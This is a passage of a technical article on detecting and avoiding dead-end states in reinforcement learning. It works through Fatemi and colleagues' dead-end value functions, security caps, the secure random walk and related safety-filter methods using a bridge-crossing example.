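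They then removed right turns from the training data. The program began to mark states as unsafe if the only escape was a right turn. The records of walkers who always waited at C have the same problem.

In one recording of a simulated robot trying to lift a block from between two others, V turned negative at step 14, as the outer blocks began to tip. The failure classifier reacted at step 28, when they had fallen. With the real bag of sweets, a deliberately poor control policy spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. Adding the safety filter reduced this to 4 runs, and in three of those only one sweet spilled. The filter also worked on bags of other colours but failed on two of three stiffer bags of another brand. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, failure classifier and value function can all be wrong.

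Later papers look at these errors separately. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case no filter can treat them differently. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the predicted latent states with those computed from new observations. Its filter then takes a range of latent states around each prediction, wider when recent errors have been large, and uses the lowest V in that range. This makes the robot more cautious, but it makes a negative V weaker evidence of a dead-end.

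When the world model's predictions are random, Nakamura and colleagues average V over the possible next states, so a negative value does not mean that failure is certain. In the bridge example, with a margin of −1 for failure, +1 elsewhere and no discounting, the value of a state is 1 − 2p, where p is its lowest achievable probability of failure. B has a value of 17/19, but C has a value of −1/19 and so counts as doomed, although a walker there has a 47% chance of surviving.

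### Learning which starts are feasible

Training can also fail because nobody knows in advance which starting conditions allow an escape. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a car approaching another from behind, where the weather limits its braking and its initial speed varies. If training samples these conditions evenly, the policy gets little practice at the rare, difficult ones. If training always uses the worst condition, a crash will be unavoidable and the policy will learn nothing.

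Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, trains a policy and a classifier of feasible conditions together. It relies on an asymmetry. In a deterministic system, one safe run proves that a starting condition is feasible, at least for the length of the run. A crash proves nothing, because a better policy might have avoided it. The program therefore keeps a permanent list of conditions that some run has survived, and trains the classifier on a mixture of this list and the latest runs. For a condition θ, the ideal classifier's output is

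[ α p_D(θ) + (1 − α) p_π(θ) ρ(θ) ] / [ α p_D(θ) + (1 − α) ρ(θ) ]

Here p_D is the density of conditions on the list, ρ is the density of conditions in the latest runs, p_π is the current policy's success rate, and α sets the proportions of the mixture.

The classifier outputs 0 for an infeasible condition, because the condition is never on the list and no policy survives it. If an earlier policy survived a condition but the current one always fails it, the output is 0.5, given equal densities and α = 0.5, the default in the experiments. The latest runs alone would give 0. The output is also 0 for a feasible condition that no run has yet survived, so the classifier can support a claim that a condition is feasible but not that it is infeasible.

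The program uses this uncertainty by training on conditions that the classifier rates as infeasible. It also returns to feasible conditions that the current policy handles badly, and continues to sample from the original range. In one task, a one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot had mastered the flat ground, a third of the training moved to the gap, and it eventually learned to recover there. Across the robot simulations, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult conditions than the best existing method. Coverage fell sharply when they removed the training on apparently infeasible conditions.

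The method by So and colleagues assumes deterministic dynamics, and they have no proof that its training converges. In a random system, a single safe run would show that the start was not a dead-end, but the run might have been lucky. Because the true set of feasible conditions was unknown in the tests, So and colleagues counted a condition as feasible if any method had ever survived it. They left conditions that no method survived out of the scores, whether those were dead-ends or merely too hard for all the methods.

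## Learning a value function that marks dead-ends

The methods above need either a list of all transitions or a margin that measures how close the system is to failure. Many problems have neither. A hospital record, for example, contains measurements, treatments and an outcome, but nobody has a formula for a patient's distance from death. In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues introduced a value function that an agent can learn from experience if it receives a signal whenever it fails. The value is −1 in a dead-end and higher everywhere else.

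### A problem in which only failure counts

The auxiliary problem keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of the original MDP and replaces its rewards. The agent receives −1 for entering a failure state and 0 for every other transition, and γ is 1, so nothing is discounted. Terminal states have a value of 0 because nothing happens after them. The optimal values Q_D and V_D satisfy

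Q_D(s, a) = Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) [ r_D(s′) + V_D(s′) ], with V_D(s) = max_a Q_D(s, a)

where r_D(s′) is −1 if s′ is a failure state and 0 otherwise.

A run can fail only once, so its return is −1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The expected return of a policy is therefore minus its probability of failure, and the best policy is the one least likely to fail. So −V_D(s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from s, and −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking action a in s. The original rewards do not affect these values.

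V_D(s) = −1 exactly when s is a dead-end. From a dead-end, every policy fails with probability 1, so every policy has an expected return of −1. Conversely, if V_D(s) = −1, even the best policy fails with probability 1, so all the others do too. Since V_D is the largest Q_D over the actions, every action in a dead-end has a Q_D of −1.

### Three ways to fail

In their 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues split −Q_D into three probabilities by sorting the possible next states. If the next state is a dead-end, it contributes −1 to the sum in the equation above, because its value is −1. If it is a failure state, it also contributes −1, this time through the reward. A good terminal state contributes 0. Any other state contributes its own V_D, which is minus the risk that remains there under the best policy. Adding these up gives

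−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the action leads directly to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that it leads directly to failure. M_D is the probability that it leads directly to neither but the agent fails later despite taking the best actions from then on.

Using the risks already calculated for the bridge, 1/19 at B and 10/19 at C, the values are as follows.

| State | Action | P_D | F_D | M_D | Q_D |
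|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | −0.053 |
| | jump | 0.5 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.526 |
| B | walk | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | −0.053 |
| | run | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C | climb | 0.5 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.526 |
| | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| H | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 | any | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D2 | any | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

V_D is therefore −0.053 at S and B, −0.526 at C, 0 at H and −1 at D1 and D2.

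Walking from B cannot lead directly to a dead-end, so P_D and F_D are both 0. All of its risk is in M_D, because the walker may slip to C and fall from there. A Q_D of −1 means the action is certain to lead to a dead-end or failure. A state is a dead-end only when every action has this value, so C is not a dead-end even though waiting there has a Q_D of −1.

### Why nothing is discounted

D1 and D2 have the same value although D2 is one step closer to failure. Every state in a dead-end a thousand steps long would also have that value.

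With a discount factor of 0.99, certain failure in exactly 14 steps has a value of −0.99¹³, or about −0.88. An 88% chance of failing on the next step has the same value. A discounted value therefore doesn't separate how likely failure is from how soon it comes. To identify dead-ends from discounted values, one has to know how long failure can take, as Zhang and colleagues assume when they set their threshold.

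Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's patent application is inconsistent about the rewards for transitions into dead-ends. They set the discount factor to 1, but also say that these rewards end up between −1 and 0, depending on the time to failure. Under their own definition, the rewards stay at 0 and the dead-ends have a value of exactly −1.

Without a discount (γ = 1), the equation may have several solutions if the agent can avoid every terminal state forever. A discount factor below 1 guarantees a single solution, as it did for the safety equation, because each application of the equation shrinks any error by at least that factor.

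### Good outcomes and endless loops

In the mirror problem, the agent receives +1 for entering a good terminal state and 0 for everything else, again without discounting. Its optimal values, Q_R and V_R, are the highest achievable probabilities of a good outcome. V_R is 1 in a rescue state and 0 in a dead-end. On the bridge, V_R is 18/19 at S and B and 9/19 at C, which is 1 + V_D in each case.

1 + Q_D is the best chance of not failing. Fatemi and colleagues describe it as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome", which is the same thing only if the agent cannot go on forever. Suppose the walker at B can also stand still. A walker who always does so never falls, so V_D(B) rises to 0 and 1 + V_D(B) to 1, but the best chance of reaching the goal is still 18/19.

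On the ledge L, where the walker is stuck but safe, V_D and V_R are both 0. In a dead-end, V_D is −1 and V_R is 0. V_R alone is enough to identify dead ends in the AI planning sense, which are states from which the goal can't be reached, but V_D is needed to identify states from which failure is certain.

The two problems are more closely related than they look. Adding 1 to every non-terminal value turns the equation for V_D into the equation for V_R, so the same equation governs both. When the walker can stand still at B, it becomes

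V(B) = max { V(B), value of the best other action }

and any V(B) from −1/19 to 0 satisfies it. The true V_D is the highest solution, 0, while V_R − 1 is the lowest, −1/19.

The solution a program finds depends on its starting values. For the probability of reaching a target, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that applying the equation repeatedly leads to the smallest solution when starting from 0 and the largest when starting from 1. So for V_D, a program starting from 0 finds the true V_D, and one starting from −1 finds V_R − 1.

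*On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that if the agent cannot stay forever in any set of non-terminal states, there is only one solution, and every initial estimate leads to it. The original bridge meets this condition. After four rounds, the estimate for B is −0.05 starting from 0 and −0.055 starting from −1, and the true value, −0.0526, lies between them.

Learning from samples is harder when loops exist. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, give an example with one decision. The first action leaves the agent where it is, and the second reaches the target half the time and otherwise ends the run in failure. Any value of ½ or more for staying put satisfies the equation for Q_R. Q-learning may therefore settle on a value that is too high, in which case the agent stays put forever and never reaches the target.

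Xuan and Wang's algorithm first uses discounting to find the states from which a given policy can never reach the target. These are exactly the states whose discounted value is 0. The algorithm fixes them at 0 and then learns undiscounted values for the others, which now have a unique solution. It changes the policy only where another action is strictly better, and they prove that it ends with an optimal policy if the estimates are accurate enough. The program treats estimates below a cut-off as 0, and the cut-off must be smaller than the smallest positive discounted value.

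### How far dead-ends are from everything else

Estimates are rarely exactly −1, so using them to mark dead-ends requires a threshold. Fatemi and colleagues prove that there is a threshold δ_D between −1 and 0, the same for all states and actions, such that Q_D(s, a) is at least δ_D unless a is certain to lead to a dead-end or failure.

With finitely many states and actions, a threshold can always separate the actions valued at −1 from the rest, because Q_D takes only finitely many values and one of those above −1 must be the lowest. On the bridge, that value is −0.526, for jumping and climbing, so the threshold can be anywhere between −1 and −0.526. The gap is 9/19, about 0.47, so a threshold halfway across would still classify every action correctly if no estimate were off by more than 0.23.

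The published proof needs a small correction. The maximum of P_D + F_D + M_D is taken over all actions in states that are not dead-ends, including waiting at C, where the sum is 1, which would leave no gap. The maximum has to exclude such actions, as the wording of the theorem does.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri point out that the gap does not depend on how long dead-end trajectories last. It does depend on the transition probabilities and can be tiny. For example, a walker who has to make 20 jumps in a row, each with a 50% chance of a fatal fall, has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so V_D at the start is about −0.999999. The start is not a dead-end, but a learner would need about a million attempts, on average, to see one success.

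Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that, under a fixed policy in an MDP with n states, the probability of reaching a target is either 0 or at least pⁿ, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The bridge has eight states, including the two endings, and p is 0.1. The guaranteed gap between 0 and the lowest positive probability of reaching the target is therefore only 10⁻⁸, although the actual gap is 0.47. Someone who knows only p and n can rely only on the guaranteed gap.

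Brázdil and colleagues give a learning algorithm that produces upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target. With high probability, the bounds are correct and eventually come within a chosen distance of each other. For an MDP with 10 states, 20 actions and a smallest probability of 0.1, the constant that determines how much data the algorithm needs is about 10²⁶, even if the bounds are allowed to be 0.1 apart. Brázdil and colleagues call such constants infeasible in practice. Ordinary Q-learning often needs far less data, but it gives no bound on the error in its estimates.

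In a continuous state space, the gap can disappear. When the braking car's maximum deceleration is known, the gap is clear because V_D is 0 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other. Suppose instead that the driver doesn't know the maximum, which is fixed for each run and equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s². At 20 m/s and a distance of d metres, the car can stop only if the maximum is at least 200/d m/s².

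| Distance from the wall | Chance of stopping under full braking | V_D |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 m or more | 100% | 0 |
| 30 m | 67% | −0.33 |
| 26 m | 15% | −0.85 |
| 25.1 m | 1.6% | −0.984 |
| 25 m or less | 0 | −1 |

At exactly 25 metres, the driver survives only if the car decelerates at exactly 8 m/s², which has probability 0. V_D approaches −1 without a jump, so any threshold above −1 also marks as dead-ends some positions from which the car might stop. Fatemi and colleagues say in a footnote that their results extend to continuous states if integrals replace the sums. This works for splitting −Q_D into three probabilities, but the threshold theorem also needs a lowest value above −1, which this example lacks.

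### How the warning travels backwards

Q-learning can estimate Q_D from single steps, using the update from the first section with the auxiliary reward and γ = 1.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 1, so each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. During the first fall from the bridge, the agent updates D1 while the estimate for D2 is still 0, so only the estimate for D2 drops to −1. The estimate for D1 drops to −1 on the second fall, and the agent can learn a warning about jumping from S only when it next jumps into D1.

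Learning takes longer when there are more actions. V_D is the value of the best action, and an untried action still has an estimate of 0, so a dead-end looks perfectly safe until the agent has tried every action there. If a fall passed through ten states with five actions each, the estimate at the top could not reach −1 before the fiftieth fall. Storing the steps and replaying them in reverse order would help, but the agent would still need at least five falls to try every action. A dead-end's value takes longer to learn when the fall passes through more states, although the final value is the same.

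In Life-Gate, Fatemi and colleagues stopped Q-learning before it had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for V_R separated the dead-ends from most other states. Some dead-ends in the top row of the region still had estimates that were too high, and V_R was wrong in one corner of the map. Fatemi and colleagues also suggest a V_D threshold of −0.2 as an early warning. In a state with a true V_D of −0.2, the agent has an 80% chance of avoiding failure, so a flag at that level indicates danger rather than a dead-end.

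V_R provides a second check, since a true dead-end must have both a low V_R and a low V_D. If both values were exact, the check would be redundant on a problem without loops. When they are estimates, it can catch an error in one of them, though less reliably if the same gap in the data caused errors in both.

### Which values have to be right

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that some estimates can be poor without hiding the most direct dangers. Let q be an estimate of Q_D that meets three conditions:

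- q(s, a) = −1 for every action in every dead-end.
- No estimate is higher than its own target, so q(s, a) ≤ Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) [ r_D(s′) + max_{a′} q(s′, a′) ].
- No estimate is above 0.

In the target, next states that are dead-ends contribute −P_D(s, a), failure states contribute −F_D(s, a), and the remaining states contribute at most 0. Therefore

q(s, a) ≤ −P_D(s, a) − F_D(s, a)

The estimated risk, −q, is then never lower than the chance that the action leads directly to a dead-end or failure. The limit on exploration in the next section relies only on this. If the estimates in dead-ends have only reached −0.9, the guarantee weakens in proportion, so an action that leads to a dead-end 80% of the time might have an estimated risk of only 72%.

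To mark dead-ends, the value function only needs to be accurate at the dead-ends themselves. A dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to failure, so its value doesn't depend on any other states. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that learning what to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning the best policy, at least when the value estimates are stored in a table and all start at −1.

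The second condition must hold for every state and action, including those the agent has not tried. If estimates start at 0 and the agent has never jumped from S, its estimate for jumping there is still 0 after it learns from other falls that D1 is a dead-end. The target for jumping is then −0.5, so the condition fails. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start from 0 and say that their safeguard works before the estimates converge, but they argue this by setting each estimate equal to its target, which does not hold for an untried jump.

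Starting the value function at −1 everywhere satisfies all three conditions immediately, but it also marks every state as a dead-end before the agent has learned anything. The result still holds, because a function that is −1 everywhere never underestimates danger. But the result doesn't rule out false alarms, so it cannot support a claim that a particular state is a dead-end.

### Missed dead-ends and invented ones

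Estimates that are too high hide dead-ends. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. Suppose that a dead-end has 25 actions, each with a correct value of −1, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about −0.8 on average. If that value becomes the target for the previous state, the error carries over and can grow at every step back. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping all estimates between −1 and 0, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

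Value estimates that are too low lead to states being wrongly marked as dead-ends, and the starting values alone can cause this error. For example, records of many bridge crossings might include every action except climbing, because everyone who reached C waited. The estimates then depend on the starting values.

| State | Starting from 0 | Starting from −1 | True V_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.053 |
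| C | 0 | −1 | −0.526 |
| D1, D2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

From the same records, one learner estimates that C is perfectly safe and the other that it is a dead-end. More records of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the value of climbing would stay at its initial value. Running both learners does show where data is missing, since their estimates agree at D1 and D2 but not at C. A neural network doesn't keep a fixed initial value for an untried action but extrapolates from other states and actions, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

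### Why not simply predict failure?

A simpler approach would be to train a program on past records to predict, from the current state, whether the run will end in failure. The program would learn from the final outcome of each record, so it could predict as far ahead as Q_D. Fatemi and colleagues call supervised learning short-sighted compared with value functions, but they are describing learning from immediate outcomes. The more important difference between this program and Q_D is whose behaviour each prediction assumes.

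The predictor estimates the risk under the recorded behaviour, whereas −V_D is the risk under the best policy. If everyone at S goes, everyone at B walks, and half of those at C climb while the other half wait, an accurate predictor would estimate the risk at 77% for C and 7.7% for B, compared with 53% and 5.3% under the best policy.

The predicted risk cannot be lower than −V_D if both are accurate. A prediction clearly below 100% therefore shows that a state is not a dead-end, because some people survived it. A prediction of 100% could mean either that nothing would have helped or that nobody tried what would have helped.

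A safety critic estimates the risk of an action under a given policy, so whether it identifies dead-ends depends on that policy. In Zhang and colleagues' version, without discounting, the critic's value is the probability of failure under the policy. Its equation averages over the policy's next actions, while the equation for Q_D uses the best next action. If the policy is the best possible recovery policy, the critic's value equals −Q_D.

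Using the value of the best next action also lets a learner combine parts of different records. Suppose some walkers climb from C back to B, then run and fall to their deaths every time, while others start at B and walk across safely. Everyone who was at C died, so the predictor puts the risk there at 100%. Q-learning can combine the first group's climb with the second group's walk and find that C is not a dead-end, even though no record shows anyone surviving from there. This is correct only if B is the same state for both groups. If the climbers arrive exhausted and the records omit this, walking might not have saved them.

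Zhang and colleagues see their critic's ability to combine poor trajectories into a good one as a strength, but warn that it causes errors about actions outside the data to accumulate. They therefore use a form of regression that learns from the recorded actions without using the critic's estimates for other actions. If everyone at C had waited, a critic trained this way would have learned only that waiting is fatal, and would have marked C as a dead-end.

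## Limiting exploration by the risk of a dead-end

An agent that knows nothing about a task has to try actions to find out what they do, and the simplest way is to choose them at random. A walker who does this reaches the goal about 57% of the time on the small bridge, but hardly ever on a long one.

Suppose a bridge has 25 places in a row and the only reward is at the far end. Each place has four actions. One moves the walker forward, one moves the walker back (or, at the first place, does nothing), and the other two step off the edge into a fall. A walker who chooses at random has a 50% chance of stepping off at every move, so the fall begins after two moves on average. If each fall lasts 20 steps, the walker spends about 91% of the time in dead-ends. Only about one attempt in 42 trillion gets across, or one in 413,000 if the bridge has 11 places.

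In their 2019 paper, Fatemi and colleagues call this combination of many dead-ends and distant rewards the bridge effect. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give a test for it: for every number of steps N above 1, an agent acting at random is less likely to reach a positive reward in N steps than to enter a dead-end. The long bridge passes this test but the small one does not, because a random walker there has a 56% chance of reaching the goal within three steps and a 43% chance of entering the dead-end region. (Elsewhere the patent application compares dead-ends with failures instead of rewards. The small bridge would pass that version, simply because falling takes time.)

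*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes a similar problem, the "blind cliff walk", in which the only reward comes at the end of a row of N states. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, or about 34 million for N = 25. If a recording of one success is available, training from it reduces the growth from exponential to quadratic.

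The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including dead-ends. Fatemi gave this as the motivation in a talk on the paper, according to Abel's conference notes, *ICML 2019* (2019). Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri offer a theorem with a weaker requirement. If the task's value estimates start at 0, a secure exploring agent has to keep returning only to states that are not dead-ends. Their definition rules out positive rewards in dead-ends, so a starting estimate of 0 is never too low there. It is correct if the task gives a reward of 0 for failing. If the task penalises failure, 0 is too high, and the agent still has to enter dead-ends to correct the estimate.

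### The security condition

The security condition limits how often an agent may choose a dangerous action. If action a in state s leads directly to a dead-end or failure with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ:

P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. A policy is secure if it meets the condition for every λ between 0 and 1. The strictest case is λ = P_D + F_D, so the whole condition amounts to

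π(s, a) ≤ 1 − P_D(s, a) − F_D(s, a)

This is the 2021 version. The original version counts only dead-ends, not immediate failures, and swaps the roles of λ and 1 − λ.

An exploring agent cannot apply the condition directly, because it knows neither the transition probabilities nor which states are dead-ends. But it can learn Q_D, and Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is secure if it satisfies

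π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The proof uses the earlier result that −Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D. M_D is a probability and cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least P_D + F_D. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then −Q_D is too, and 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ. A policy that stays below 1 + Q_D therefore also stays below 1 − λ.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call 1 + Q_D the security cap. This cap is stricter than the condition, and the difference is M_D, the risk that remains after the next step.

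| State | Action | Limit under the condition | Cap, 1 + Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 1 | 0.947 |
| | jump | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| B | walk | 1 | 0.947 |
| | run | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | climb | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| | wait | 0 | 0 |

An agent can use the cap with any exploration method. If a method would make the walker jump from S 80% of the time, the cap reduces this to 47.4%. The walker then goes the other 52.6% of the time, well below the cap for going.

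### The secure random walk

The simplest use of the cap is the secure random walk, which Fatemi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It makes the probability of each action proportional to its cap:

π(s, a) = [1 + Q_D(s, a)] / Σ_{a′} [1 + Q_D(s, a′)]

At S, the caps are 18/19 for going and 9/19 for jumping. Dividing each cap by their sum, 27/19, gives the walker a 2/3 probability of going and a 1/3 probability of jumping.

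The agent has to learn Q_D while it explores. All the estimates start at 0, which makes every action equally likely. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call this a "presumption of innocence". The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an action using the formula above and the current estimates. If every action in the state has an estimate of −1, choose uniformly, since no choice can help.
2. Take the action and observe the next state and the task's reward.
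3. Update the estimate of Q_D by Q-learning, with −1 for failure and no discounting.
4. Update a second value function, for the task itself, using the task's own rewards and discount factor.

The agent learns two value functions from the same experience. The first controls exploration, and the second eventually provides the policy for the task.

The exploring agent does not always take the safest action, because an agent that can stand still might then do so forever and never find the goal.

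On the long bridge, the secure random walk gradually stops stepping off the edge. The table shows how much this helps, assuming every step off has the same estimate and steps forward or back have an estimate of 0.

| Estimate for stepping off | Chance of stepping off at each move | Average attempts per crossing, 25 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42 trillion |
| −0.8 | 16.7% | 2 million |
| −0.9 | 9.1% | 26,000 |
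| −0.95 | 4.8% | 1,100 |
| −0.99 | 1.0% | 16 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

An estimate of −0.8 makes a crossing about 20 million times as likely, but the walker still falls on nearly every attempt. With estimates of −1, the walker moves forward or back at random and reaches the end after 600 moves on average. This average grows roughly with the square of the bridge's length.

The number of falls needed to learn the estimates grows in proportion to the length of the bridge, whereas the number of attempts a purely random walker needs to cross it grows exponentially. Once the states in the fall have a value of −1, each update with α = 0.1 moves the estimate for stepping off a tenth of the remaining way to −1, so the estimate reaches −0.99 after 44 falls. The long bridge has 48 ways to step off, two in each place before the last, so bringing all of them to that level would take about 2,100 falls.

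### The bridge game

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the secure random walk on a game much like the long bridge. The agent starts at one end and has to reach the other, and any step off the bridge begins a fall of random length.

They compared it with Q-learning under three standard methods of exploration, on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15. The first, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Boltzmann exploration gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability, and count-based exploration favours actions that the agent has seldom tried. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say that training with these methods may take millions of episodes. (They also say that all three were slower at length 13 than at length 15, which is probably a slip.)

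The paper tests the secure random walk on bridges of length 11, 15, 20 and 25. At length 25, it converged in under 3,000 episodes. The paper estimates that conventional Q-learning might need tens of millions, but it reports runs of the standard methods only at lengths 11 and 15, where the secure random walk was also much faster.

In another test, with a bridge of length 11, the agent explored securely only part of the time and otherwise acted greedily, taking the action with the highest task value. Training was fastest when it never acted greedily. This is probably because the task values are all 0 until the agent first crosses the bridge, so until then a greedy choice is no better than a random one, and the cap does not apply to greedy choices.

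The game suits the secure random walk well. Every step off the bridge is certain to end in failure, and every place on the bridge has a safe action. The true caps are therefore all 0 or 1, and the agent, unlike the walker at C, never has to choose between two risky actions.

### Montezuma's Revenge and neural networks

Fatemi and colleagues also tested the secure random walk on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains why the game is so hard to explore. To get the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of ε-greedy exploration. Many wrong moves lose the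 player a life, so the game resembles a long bridge.

The game has too many states for a table, so the secure random walk needs a neural network to estimate Q_D. A network can produce values outside the range from −1 to 0. An estimate of −1.05, for example, would give an action a weight of −0.05, which cannot be turned into a probability. Clipping every estimate to between −1 and 0 prevents this.

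Clipping makes the probabilities valid but not necessarily accurate. A network's overestimates can still break the guarantee that applies while the values are being learned. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end. If the network values dead-ends at −0.9 instead of −1, the agent can choose that action up to 28% of the time instead of 20%, even if the other assumptions hold.

Networks can also forget, because training on other states can change the estimate for stepping off a bridge, which in a table stays the same until the agent steps off there again. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) found that deep Q-networks performed poorly on two toy problems and argued that the networks can forget disasters that have become rare under the current policy. An agent may therefore repeat an avoidable mistake occasionally for as long as it trains. This is a particular concern for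 secure exploration, because the better the agent avoids falls, the fewer falls its recent data contains. If the estimate then drifts back towards 0, the cap rises and the agent starts to fall again.

Staying alive is also not enough to solve *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the player still has to find the key. On a bridge, by contrast, a walker who never steps off soon reaches the end by chance, since there is nowhere else to go. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri point out that an agent can combine the security cap with other exploration methods. For example, a count-based method could direct the agent towards new places while the cap limits dangerous moves.

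### When no policy can obey the cap

At C, the cap is 0.474 for climbing and 0 for waiting. The two probabilities must add up to 1, but the caps add up to only 0.474, so no policy can satisfy both caps. The secure random walk divides each cap by this sum, which gives climbing a probability of 1, more than twice its cap.

Although the cap is stricter than necessary, the security condition itself sets limits of 0.5 and 0 at C, so no policy can be secure there. The theorem is still true, but no policy at C can meet its premise.

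Abel's notes give the theorem on the condition that at least one action in the state has a value other than −1. This condition excludes dead-ends, where every cap is 0, but not C, where climbing has a value of −0.526. The caps must also add up to at least 1, so that dividing them by their sum never raises a probability above its cap and the secure random walk is secure. The sums at S and B are 1.42 and 1.55, so both states meet this requirement. If all n actions in a state have the same risk, that risk can be at most 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two actions and 80% for five.

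The secure random walk always climbs at C, which is the right choice even though it violates the security condition. The condition limits how often an action is taken based only on that action's danger, regardless of whether the alternatives are worse. If doctors followed it literally, they could give a treatment that saves half of all patients to at most half of their patients, even if every other option was certain to fail.

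The cap can make a good policy worse. The best policy at B is to walk every time, but the cap for walking is 0.947, so an agent that obeys it has to run at least 5.3% of the time. If the agent does this once and then follows the best policy, its risk of failure rises from 5.3% to 7.1%. That extra risk may be acceptable while the agent is still finding out which action is best, but it makes no sense afterwards.

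Fatemi and colleagues also prove a corresponding result for good outcomes. Suppose an action has a probability of at least λ of leading directly to a rescue state or a good outcome. A policy that chooses every action with probability at least Q_R will choose that action with probability at least λ. At B, however, walking leads to H with probability 0.9 and running with probability 0.6, so the policy would have to choose walking at least 90% of the time and running at least 60%, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100%. The same problem arises whenever a state has two actions that are both certain to succeed.

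### Secure policies that usually fail

Even where a policy can meet the condition, a "secure" agent may still be likely to reach a dead-end. On a path of 20 steps, for example, the agent might choose at each step between two actions that each have a 10% chance of leading to a dead-end. The condition allows each action a probability of up to 0.9, so an agent that chooses between them at random is secure at every step. But its chance of completing the path is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and no other policy could do better.

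Here, no policy can satisfy the caps, although the condition is easy to meet. At the first step, 1 + Q_D is 0.12 for each of the two actions, because Q_D includes the risk of all 20 steps. The caps therefore add up to only 0.24, but the action probabilities must add up to 1.

The condition can also permit a lot of unnecessary danger. Suppose the walker at S has a controller with one button for going and ten buttons that all make it jump. Each jump button has a cap of 0.474, so the secure random walk presses each one with probability 1/12. Each probability is far below the cap, but the walker now jumps 5/6 of the time instead of 1/3.

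In general, the condition puts only a loose limit on the danger of a single step. Write p_a for the probability that action a leads directly to a dead-end or failure, and π_a for the probability that the agent chooses it. A secure policy has p_a ≤ 1 − π_a for every action, so its total risk at that step is

Σ_a π_a p_a ≤ Σ_a π_a (1 − π_a) = 1 − Σ_a π_a² ≤ 1 − 1/n

where n is the number of actions. The last step holds because the sum of squares is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With two actions, a secure policy can have a 50% chance of entering a dead-end or failing at a single step. With the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, it can have a 94% chance.

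On the small bridge, a secure random walk with exact values of Q_D fails in 33% of attempts, compared with 43% for a purely random walk and 5% for the best policy. The improvement is modest because jumping and running are risky but not certain to fail, so their caps stay fairly high. On the long bridge, where every step off is fatal, exact values would eliminate the risk.

An agent that must keep its total risk below a set level needs a different kind of limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) restricts the available actions so that the agent satisfies a constraint on its undiscounted probability of staying safe, even during training. For a walker who starts at S and otherwise follows the safest policy, a total limit of 10% would allow jumping at most 10% of the time. The secure random walk jumps three times as often.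 However, shielding requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety to be known in advance. The secure random walk can start without them, but the agent has to fall in order to learn.

The security condition applies to exploration, not to the greedy policy the agent learns for the task. Suppose jumping from S also earned the walker a coin worth as much as reaching the goal. Without discounting, jumping would be worth 1 + 9/19, or about 1.47, while going would be worth 0.95. The greedy policy would then always jump, with a 53% risk of failure, unless the task's own rewards penalized falling.

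## Putting a penalty for dead-ends into the objective

The walker jumps for the coin because falling carries no penalty. Penalizing falling in the task's own reward lets a single value function cover both the task and its dangers, so there is no need to learn Q_D separately. With a penalty F for failing and no discounting, going from S is worth (18 − F)/19 and jumping is worth (28 − 10F)/19, so the walker stops jumping once F exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. If the coin were worth ten times as much as the goal, F would have to exceed 20.1.

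The right penalty depends on the task's other rewards, which have no effect on Q_D. If the task discounts later rewards, the right penalty also depends on how long the agent takes to fail.

### How large the penalty has to be
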